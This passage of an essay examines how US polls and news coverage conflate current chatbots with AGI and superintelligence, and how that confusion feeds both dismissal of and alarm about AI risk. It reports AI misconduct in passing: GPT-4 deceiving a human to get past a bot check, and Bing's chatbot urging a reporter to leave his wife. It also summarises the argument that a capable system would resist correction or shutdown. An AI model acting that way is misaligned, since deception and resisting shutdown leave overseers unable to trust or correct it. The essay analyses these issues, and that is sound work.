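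Using several terms in one survey can also make the answers harder to interpret. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used data from a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. The survey's questions mentioned "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "AI", "LLMs" and "chatbots". If people trusted one of these more than another, the reason might be the technology or only the word.

*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on its poll with YouGov, says that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people misusing them. Asking about these behaviours is more specific than asking about "AI", but it still leaves unclear which systems respondents had in mind. After July's Hugging Face breach, they could have been thinking of a system that already existed.

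Quinnipiac University asked specifically about future systems: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Its report *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that 73% were very or somewhat concerned. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that the polling firm Data for Progress used similar wording in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and that about three in five likely voters in each state agreed that AI "could eventually" pose a risk to humanity's survival.

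Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence by name. The communications firm Bryson Gillette did so at the end of September, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building it. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. That definition was useful because Trump signed his "Super Intelligence" order the same week. By November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that a Meta executive who wrote that superintelligence was arriving didn't mean the president's word for AI. Pollsters who now ask Americans about superintelligence without defining it can't know which meaning respondents had in mind.

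The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI on those conditions with people who would never accept it.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that a September poll by Data for Progress used a single question to ask about temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence. A voter who wanted only the ban had to accept or reject both. The poll Greg Casar cites in favour of his ban may be this one, which doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

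Here are the main polls, grouped by the system in the question. All are from 2026 except the poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank.

| System in the question | Poll | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | Pew, June | 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| AI in daily life | Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | 53% expect more harm than good, 34% more good |
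| AI's effect on society now | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 adults | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| "AI", unspecified | AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64% say it is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| "AI", unspecified | Politico/Public First, September | 2,064 adults | Risk of destroying humanity: 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The "growth of AI" | ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 2,545 adults | 33% see a high risk of human extinction |
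| AI models acting on their own | CBS/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Most worry that models will harm people |
| Future AI systems | Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | 38% very concerned about human survival, 35% somewhat |
| AI "eventually" | Data for Progress, October | Over 3,000 likely voters in three states | 60–65% agree it could put human survival at risk |
| Superintelligence, defined | Bryson Gillette, September | 1,000 registered voters | 58% oppose building it; 61% expect little or no human control |
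| Superintelligence | AIPI/YouGov, 2023 | 1,118 adults | 63% want regulation to prevent it, 16% disagree |
| Advanced AI and superintelligence | Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support pausing one and banning the other |

### What can be compared

AP-NORC's 64% and Quinnipiac's 73% come from polls conducted at almost the same time. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report, dates the AP-NORC interviews to September 24–28, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* dates Quinnipiac's to September 24–27. But the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much more people fear the future than the present. "Too fast" is a judgement about speed, and people could make it because they worry about chatbots in schools, electricity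 bills or the end of the world.

The polls on extinction are easier to compare, and roughly a third of Americans seem seriously worried that AI could end humanity. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned. In Politico's, 37% thought destruction almost certain or a significant risk. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Quinnipiac's and Politico's headline figures are higher mostly because they include weaker answers. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", and Politico's 63%, reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, includes people who saw a "moderate" risk.

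Quinnipiac was the only one of the three to specify future systems, yet its figure for strong concern is close to the others. People asked about extinction may imagine a future machine without prompting, since probably few think that today's ChatGPT will kill everyone, but the scales differ too much to be sure. A question about "AI" and extinction may therefore be clearer than one about whether "AI" is good for society.

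Even answers to a question about future AI don't show how people think the harm would happen. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking about a terrorist using a capable AI assistant, and hardly at all about losing control of AI.

The answers a poll offers affect its results at least as much as the system it asks about. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico reported support for pausing or continuing the development of more advanced models, and 48% favoured a pause. Many people who would choose "slow down" seem to choose "pause" when the alternative is to continue. Advocates and opponents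 of a pause can therefore cite different levels of support, 48% or 30%, without misreporting either poll.

In the ABC poll, 57% of respondents called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. This gap may not mean that they pictured a handy chatbot when they considered themselves and something more alarming when they considered society, because people often judge their own situation more kindly than the country's. In Quinnipiac's March poll, which Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study* covers, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried about their own job. Both questions were about work, so respondents there probably weren't imagining different systems.

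Differences in sampling also make polls harder to compare. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, and cites a poll that anyone could sign up for, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. YouGov weights its answers, but its panels consist of people who signed up, so small differences between CBS's results and Quinnipiac's wouldn't mean much.

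### How reports change the question

Even when pollsters word a question carefully, reports of the results can obscure what it was about. The title of Quinnipiac's release mentions a "potential threat to human survival" but leaves out that the question concerned future systems. Roser quotes the question accurately, then summarises the 73% as people who believe there is a risk that "AI" could threaten humanity's survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) goes further, reporting that more than half of Politico's respondents believe "AI platforms" could wipe out humanity, when they had rated the risk from AI. "Platforms" sounds like products, so readers may conclude that most Americans think ChatGPT could wipe out humanity.

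CBS reported in its article that Americans worry AI will harm people, but it presented that worry as a prediction in the title of its video, Salvanto's *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*. People worry about many things they don't expect to happen, such as house fires.

The oldest example in the table is the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, which asked about superintelligence but was reported as being about AGI. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* said that companies call superintelligence AGI, and presented the result as doubt about whether AGI should exist. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* also said the question was "specifically" about AGI. Someone who would welcome a machine as capable as an educated adult, but nothing smarter, could have supported preventing superintelligence in the poll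 and then read that they opposed AGI.

### Does the label change the answer?

To separate a word's effect from other differences between polls, researchers can run experiments that give randomly chosen groups the same text with one term changed. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, before ChatGPT existed, to test terms for software that makes or supports decisions.

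In the first study, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, with no further description. They rated "artificial intelligence" as harder for humans to control than a "computer", a "computer program" or a "robot". They also saw it as highly capable and more humanlike than most of the other terms. But when the researchers asked how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the answers did not differ significantly between terms. The explicit comparison with people may have led participants to treat every term as "not a human".

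In the second study, 622 people read a short story in which a system, or in one version a human manager, assigned maintenance work or rated an employee's phone calls. Readers trusted the system more, and thought its decisions fairer, when the story called it an "algorithm" than when it called it "artificial intelligence". The choice of term could also change a study's conclusion about whether people trust machines as much as humans. When the task was assigning work, readers trusted a "computer program" about as much as a human manager, but they trusted "artificial intelligence" less.

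A label can therefore change how people see a system when they know almost nothing else about it. Langer and colleagues didn't test "superintelligence" or "AGI", so their results don't show that "superintelligence" would frighten people more than "AI". Most of their participants were British, and ChatGPT has since given nearly everyone a concrete example of AI.

A newer experiment suggests that wording matters less when people have more information. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Half read versions that made the systems sound human, with phrases such as "how they think", and the rest read neutral versions. On nearly every outcome, including loss of control and AI's effect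 on society, the combined results for both technologies pointed to little or no difference between the wordings.

A separate group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" texts, a set of articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to a text's subject than to its style. The evidence was inconclusive on whether this group became more worried about losing control. That is surprising given the subject of the articles, but the sample was small and the questions before and after weren't identical.

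No published experiment seems to compare the labels "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence". It would be simple to run. Researchers could give each person one of the three labels and one of four descriptions:

- no description
- an assistant that answers questions and makes mistakes
- a system that matches an educated adult at most intellectual tasks
- a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field

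Everyone would then answer the same questions about worry, trust, and support for regulation, a pause and a ban. Comparing answers across labels for the same description would show the effect of the word, while comparing answers across descriptions for the same label would show whether people respond to the system described. The oddest combination, a fallible assistant called "superintelligence", now matches official usage.

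The group given no description would matter most, because people usually encounter these words without one. At the end, researchers should ask everyone what they had been picturing. If the group that saw only "AI" answered much like the people who read about the assistant, poll results about "AI" would mostly be about chatbots. If it answered like the people who read about the far more capable system, the polls would mostly be measuring fear of something that doesn't exist yet.

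The experiment would need a large sample, because wording effects can be small. When the polling firm Verasight asked about a proposal to give the public half of AI companies' stock, support was 69% without a named sponsor and 64% when respondents learned that it came from Bernie Sanders, according to Qazinform's *Americans support stronger AI oversight, new survey finds*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each. They would need at least 4,200 people to compare the three labels across all the descriptions, and about 17,000 to compare every combination.

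### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

If people confuse today's products with superintelligence, warnings about one could change how they feel about the other. Critics usually complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

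Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines with opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but hardly in style.

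The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, those readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction theory predicts. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they tested, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

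People in all the groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The ABC poll found a similar order more than two years later, in October 2026, after weeks of headlines about extinction. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of it causing human extinction.

These experiments also suggest that people don't conflate all the risks of AI into a single fear that any bad news increases. Their ratings of existential risks tended to move together, as did their ratings of immediate risks, but the two sets were statistically distinct. The small rise in the first experiment is the best sign that concern spills over from one kind of risk to the other, and the evidence for it was weaker in the third.

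Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although extinction would be far worse than misinformation. This result is hard to interpret, but some participants may have been picturing something much milder than the end of humanity.

These experiments showed people a few headlines on one occasion, so they can't establish the effect of years of coverage. They also measured individuals' opinions, whereas much of the distraction argument is about institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether warnings about extinction draw money, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms. That could happen even if citizens can worry about both, because parliaments have limited time.

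### Trusting today's tools too much

People can also make the opposite mistake and credit an existing tool with abilities that only a far more capable system would have. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a case where this could be dangerous. A city in Ohio let people text its 911 centre in 55 languages, and software translated the messages for the dispatcher.

Court and Downing visited the centre with two colleagues, one who speaks Arabic and one who speaks Nepali, and both had trouble using the system. It handled only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most of the area's Nepali speakers belong to a community that almost always texts in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The supplier had given the staff no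 data on how well the translation worked.

Court and colleagues list "AI has superhuman intelligence" among the misconceptions that lead to such decisions. They argue that a buyer who thinks a translation system is nearly superhuman will assume it works well in every language it supports. They make a similar mistake when they describe AGI as "markedly superhuman", since most definitions require only human-level ability.

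The case shows that the tool could fail badly, but it doesn't show that the city adopted it out of a belief in superhuman AI. A city might buy a mediocre translation tool because it assumes that anything is better than nothing. The staff also didn't rely on the tool blindly. They preferred voice calls, for which the city provides human interpreters, and dispatchers ask anyone who texts whether they can safely call. Court and colleagues couldn't establish for certain what kind of model did the translating.

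Surveys don't suggest that most people see current AI as superhuman. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 21% said they trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time. When the pollsters described an AI that read medical scans more accurately than humans, 81% wanted a human opinion as well, and 3% would rely on the AI alone. Langer and colleagues' participants considered "artificial intelligence" highly capable but trusted it less than an "algorithm", so people don't automatically trust what they consider powerful.

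What people tell pollsters may differ from what they do. In the same March poll, 20% said they had asked AI for medical advice. That isn't necessarily overtrust, since a person can ask a chatbot about a rash and then see a doctor. The danger is greater when nobody can check the answer. The 911 dispatcher usually can't read the original message, and the sender never sees the translation or learns that a machine produced it. A sender who knew could at least call or use simpler words.

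## How does the confusion feed both dismissal and alarm?

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts two typical views of AI. The average manager uses it to search and to polish emails, is sometimes delighted and sometimes unimpressed, and doesn't understand the fuss. A data scientist at Anthropic watches new models all day and spends weekends discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Both could be right about what they see, since the scientist works with models that the public won't get for weeks. But if they assume they are discussing the same thing, the manager will dismiss the scientist as hysterical, while the scientist will think the manager can't see what AI is capable of.

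That contrast became national news on September 8, 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Some people concluded that AI would soon kill them, and others that the researchers were delusional.

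### The dismissal

Written out in full, the usual argument for ignoring such warnings goes like this:

1. Chatbots make foolish errors.
2. Chatbots are what "AI" means.
3. The warnings are about AI.
4. So the warnings are about something that makes foolish errors, and they are fantasy.

The meaning of "AI" changes at step 3. In step 2 it means ChatGPT and its rivals, which is roughly how people use the term, but Coxon and Hubinger were warning about superintelligence. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that something that makes foolish errors can't be dangerous, and drunk drivers are a counterexample.

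Public Pressure's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, an article on a small website, tells readers who see AI miscount the letters in a word to "take it as a sign that we're still in control", but the mistake has little to do with control. Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes counting single letters awkward. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models in 2024 got such questions wrong about half the time, and that in June 2026 Google's AI was still finding Ps in "Google". In the meantime, models had improved rapidly at scientific reasoning and programming, which anyone who judged progress by the strawberry question would have missed.

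The mathematician and economist Michael Edesess makes a more serious case for dismissal in *Profound confusion vexes AI ‘doomers’* (2026). He discusses the Bing chatbot that told the reporter Kevin Roose it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. People who fear superintelligence cite this as an early case of AI behaving in ways its makers didn't intend. Edesess replies that the chatbot was predicting likely words, had learned from text like that in romance novels, and so did "precisely what it was designed to do". He concludes that AI's responses are "predictable and not inherently dangerous".

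Edesess is right that a declaration of love from a text predictor is poor evidence of a scheming mind. But "designed" can refer to the training process the developers chose or to the behaviour they wanted. Training produced the chatbot's declaration, but Microsoft didn't want it, and Roose says the company couldn't explain it. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean this gap between the behaviour that training produces and the behaviour that developers want. Edesess also treats an explanation of the chatbot as an answer to fears about superintelligence, but even a complete account of how Bing chose its words wouldn't show how a superintelligence, perhaps built by another method, would behave.

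Cal Newport, a computer scientist, avoids this mistake in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He accepts that the warnings are about superintelligence but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build one, because they rely on enlarging language models, which won't be nearly enough without many more technical innovations. A chatbot's errors are relevant to this argument because they may be signs that the method is limited. But someone would have to show that the method causes the errors and that further development won't fix them.

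In his post, Newport asserts the ceiling more than he argues for it. One reader objected that the best models scored under 2% on the ARC-AGI-3 games early in 2026 and had solved them by September. Another replied that benchmarks are only "knowledge checks", which is a weak answer because these games test learning. Even so, solving them is far from exceeding people at everything.

Newport also dismisses the labs' hope that models will design better successors, calling it a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. I. J. Good did propose the idea in 1965, but its age doesn't make it false. He also points out that AI is more than language models, which undercuts his title, because other methods may not share any limits language models have. At most, Newport's evidence could support the claim that these companies won't build superintelligence soon with language models. If true, that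 would still matter, because Coxon and Hubinger were worried about the next few years.

### The alarm

The opposite argument also takes four steps:

1. A superintelligence could end humanity.
2. AI companies say they have it, or nearly have it.
3. One of those companies made the assistant on my phone.
4. So the assistant on my phone is a threat to my life.

This argument changes its subject twice. Most of the companies' boldest claims have been about AGI, so "it" in step 2 may already mean something much weaker than a superintelligence. Step 4 then moves from a company's most advanced system to its app. If OpenAI had a dangerous superintelligence in a data centre, everyone would be at risk, including people who had never used ChatGPT, so deleting the app wouldn't help.

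News outlets seldom publish step 4, but they do publish the other steps, and readers can put them together. Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) begins with headlines that AI could kill all humans in ten years. A few paragraphs later, it reports that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to reach AGI by the end of the year. Zeteo does explain that AGI is hypothetical and that today's chatbots fall short of it, but a hurried reader could still connect the two predictions and conclude that human extinction has a known date.

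The Daily Mail came closer to making the switch itself in 2023. Allen wrote in *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google "saying the tools he helped create could end civilisation". Those tools already existed, but Hinton was mainly worried about more capable successors. The same year, Fox News published ChatGPT's predictions of doom and said that the chatbot's "warning" echoed people's growing concerns. ChatGPT had learned from text in which people had been predicting doom for decades, so the similarity was hardly surprising. The story made ChatGPT sound like an authority on the danger, and perhaps even a possible cause of it.

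Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, makes the argument about superintelligence throughout. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he says that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die. This conditional claim about a future system becomes urgent if companies are trying to build such a system and might succeed before anyone knows how to control it.

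Christiano's conclusion needs a reason to expect loss of control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual one:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and improves its own abilities, so a capable system is likely to pursue these too.
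- When people notice that the goal was wrong and try to change it or switch the system off, the system has a reason to resist.
- A superintelligence would be better at resisting than people would be at stopping it.

Today's models are relevant to this argument only as evidence of how fast companies are progressing and how well they control what they have already built. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control.

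Even this version leaves a lot unproven. It assumes a system that acts on its own goals, which isn't part of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Public warnings also often don't explain how a system that resists being switched off would go on to kill everyone. As a 2023 reply on Gizmodo put it, "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations."

The odds are guesses too. Axios collected estimates ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field. Hinton says 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Readers who compare two people's odds of "doom" may also be comparing different outcomes, as well as different systems. Hubinger's figure was for extinction, while Dario Amodei's 25% was for things going "really,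 really badly".

### Are the warnings advertising?

Many people took Hubinger's post as a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks from going public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and a company that warns its technology could end the world is also claiming that it is enormously powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this point to the BBC in the spring, and Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing the warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

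*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the warnings with the tobacco industry's response to evidence against smoking. Cigarette companies fought regulation by calling for more research, while Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. An October 2026 opinion piece on ITWeb complains that the industry first asked for money by promising abundance and now uses the dangers as "another reason to ask for more money".

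Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and treat hope and fear as a single belief. In *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), they argue that believers expect a kind of robot god that will either bring limitless abundance or wipe people out. They say both expectations make AGI seem like the only thing that matters, which helps companies raise billions and avoid accountability. They want people who hear about AGI's "promise or threat" to ask which current problems the speaker is obscuring.

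In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Amber Sinha (2026) also sees panic and hype as one phenomenon, but blames the language used to describe AI. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" implies that it normally perceives the truth, when it actually produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. Words like "rogue" suggest a mind with plans of its own. On this account, executives could mislead people even if they were all completely sincere.

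These critics are right that the hope and the fear both depend on the premise that companies can build a vastly more capable system. But that doesn't make either prediction false, and the critics still have to show that the premise is wrong. Hanna and Bender's description of ChatGPT as a program that predicts words from other words isn't enough on its own, because it describes the present product. Sinha's complaint about metaphors has a similar limit. A program can break into a company's servers whether or not it has a mind, and whether people call the event a "security failure" or a "breakout".

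A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true, either. A burglar-alarm salesman benefits from telling you about burglaries, but there may still be burglars in your street. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 essay, traces much of the fear to the same Silicon Valley circles as the hype, but concedes that the background of the people who worry "does not make them wrong". It asks for the usual scepticism, which is fair, since a warning should be discounted and checked independently if its only source stands to gain from it.

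Warnings about AI also come from people who quit AI companies and from academics. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists others who resigned from leading labs with warnings before Coxon did, including Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names signatories including Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher and one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed.

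Some people who sign warnings about AI have no chatbot to sell, so a wish to sell Claude or ChatGPT can't explain their signatures. They can still have other interests, such as research grants, a reputation, or a cause they have spent years on, and an expert on pandemics may know little about AI. Their signatures therefore don't prove the danger is real.

If fear were good advertising, one would expect every company to use it, but the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders hadn't signed its statement. Most industries hide the dangers of their products. One of Newport's readers gave the example of fossil-fuel companies, which knew about the risks in the 1970s and concealed them. In September 2026 Axios described the labs as in "full panic" about public hostility, while Senator Chris Murphy accused them of a "blind race to build a death machine first". If the warnings were meant to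 win over the public, they had failed badly, though they might still appeal to investors.

There is no direct evidence that warnings of extinction bring in money. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused this. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted both the money and the fear. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so readers who discount what AI companies say should also discount the paper's argument a little. But the argument doesn't depend on who made it, and critics could answer it by showing that investors responded to the warnings.

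*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), published ten months before Coxon's post, reported that extinction warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation either. Its tests with 1,063 people supported talking instead about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

The toughest criticism is of the companies' conduct. In June, Newport's *Dear AI Companies* called their warnings "doom trolling" and compared them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that it couldn't stop making them because of less cautious rivals. He argued that the companies should stop building if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for profit. By September he had largely given up the idea that they were insincere. He wrote that the more he talked to sources connected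 to the companies, the more he thought sincere belief explained their recklessness.

Those who believe in the danger but keep building AI usually say that someone less careful would take their place if they stopped. Newport regards this as an excuse. He may be right, but that would only show that the companies are behaving badly. It wouldn't make the danger less real, and if they are racing towards something they believe could kill everyone, outsiders have more reason to worry.

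### Which systems did the 2023 warnings mean?

Two public warnings from 2023 still shape the debate, and neither made clear which kind of AI it meant. The first, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out about four months after ChatGPT and asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It refers to several kinds of AI in about 600 words.

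| What the letter discusses | System it appears to mean |
|---|---|
| A race to "develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" | The models of early 2023 and their successors |
| Machines flooding the public with propaganda | Chatbots and image generators already in use |
| Automating all jobs | AGI |
| "Nonhuman minds" that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" | Superintelligence, or something close to it |
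| The six-month pause | The next generation of models |
| Making AI more accurate and trustworthy | "Today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" |

Only the pause has a fairly definite target, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Reuters that even this was unclear (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used in training, but didn't name a threshold. It said that products already on the market could stay on sale.

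The FAQs also answered the claim that AGI is hype. They defined AGI as "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a much higher bar than matching an educated adult. For readers who remained unconvinced, they gave examples of harm from existing systems. Researchers had shown that a drug-design model could propose new biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, and someone had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. These are good reasons to worry about existing AI, but they are weak evidence about "nonhuman minds", and the first didn't involve a chatbot.

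Critics could therefore read the letter as a fantasy about ChatGPT. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell criticized its "fearmongering and AI hype" about "imagined" digital minds. They had a point, since the letter did use the word "minds" for systems that labs were already deploying. But they also wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms from AI, including the spread of synthetic media. In fact, the letter mentions propaganda and recommends watermarks, a recommendation they praised. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more precise in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, agreeing that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were all real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

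The signatories didn't agree on what they had signed either. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", while James Koppel thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been keener to reply, but it shows that one can infer little from a name on the list. Newspapers that reported thousands of experts warning of catastrophe were counting some who mainly wanted regulators to pay attention to misinformation.

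The second warning, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify which AI, or how or when extinction might happen. The press release specifies "advanced, future AI systems", but then cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought "AI" threatened humanity's future, as if the respondents had those same systems in mind.

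The statement was deliberately brief. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explains that people found it difficult to voice their most severe concerns and that a "succinct statement" might help. The brevity probably did help to bring together people who disagreed about much else. But journalists and readers had to work out for themselves which AI it meant, and ChatGPT was the obvious candidate. WHYY's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* told readers that models could "soon" be smarter than people, under a photograph of ChatGPT's welcome screen. A frightened reader could conclude from that page that ChatGPT itself was deadly, while a sceptical one could dismiss the warning because a program that writes limericks seems harmless.

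Adding the words "advanced, future" and "systems" would have ruled out both readings, and might not have lost the statement much support. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence specifies the kind of AI it is about, and the institute's website lists 134,015 signatures for it, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. Public concern had grown in between, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

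### Does each side feed the other?

Writers on both sides use each other's exaggerations. Edesess argues for calm using stories that alarmed people had told about chatbots. The DAIR Institute needed only to quote the phrase "powerful digital minds". Newport called an Anthropic report on self-improving AI "the last straw" in June, and in September he called posts by Anthropic employees "my last straw". Sceptics can easily refute overstatements about today's systems and leave the claim about future systems unanswered.

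Overconfident dismissals also feed alarm. Public Pressure assured readers that AI wasn't about to "make unpredictable decisions on its own", an assurance the Hugging Face breach has since undermined. In 2023, New Lines Magazine found it hard to imagine AI replacing programmers "any time soon". When chatbots do something a sceptic said they never would, people can easily conclude that sceptics are wrong about superintelligence as well. But a bad forecast about a chatbot is only weak evidence about a system that nobody has built.

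Critics and journalists often argue that this exchange makes the public more dismissive or more frightened. That's plausible, but no published study seems to have tested it. Hoes and Gilardi tested a different claim, that extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms. To test this one, researchers would have to show people an exaggerated claim from one side and measure whether it pushed them towards the other.

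The alarm of September 2026 also has explanations that don't require confusion. According to Lichtenberg, Leike's resignation post in 2024 was nearly identical to Coxon's but drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. By the time Coxon posted, most Americans had turned against new data centres, so his audience already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show that Coxon was right or that his readers had mistaken ChatGPT for a superintelligence.

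## How can the same evidence support opposite conclusions?

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same AI test result for three reasons. They may be using it to test different claims. They may agree on the claim but disagree about how likely the result would be if the claim were true or false. Or they may have started with different beliefs. Conflation explains only the first kind of disagreement, so clearer terms won't settle the other two.

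### Bayes' rule and two readers

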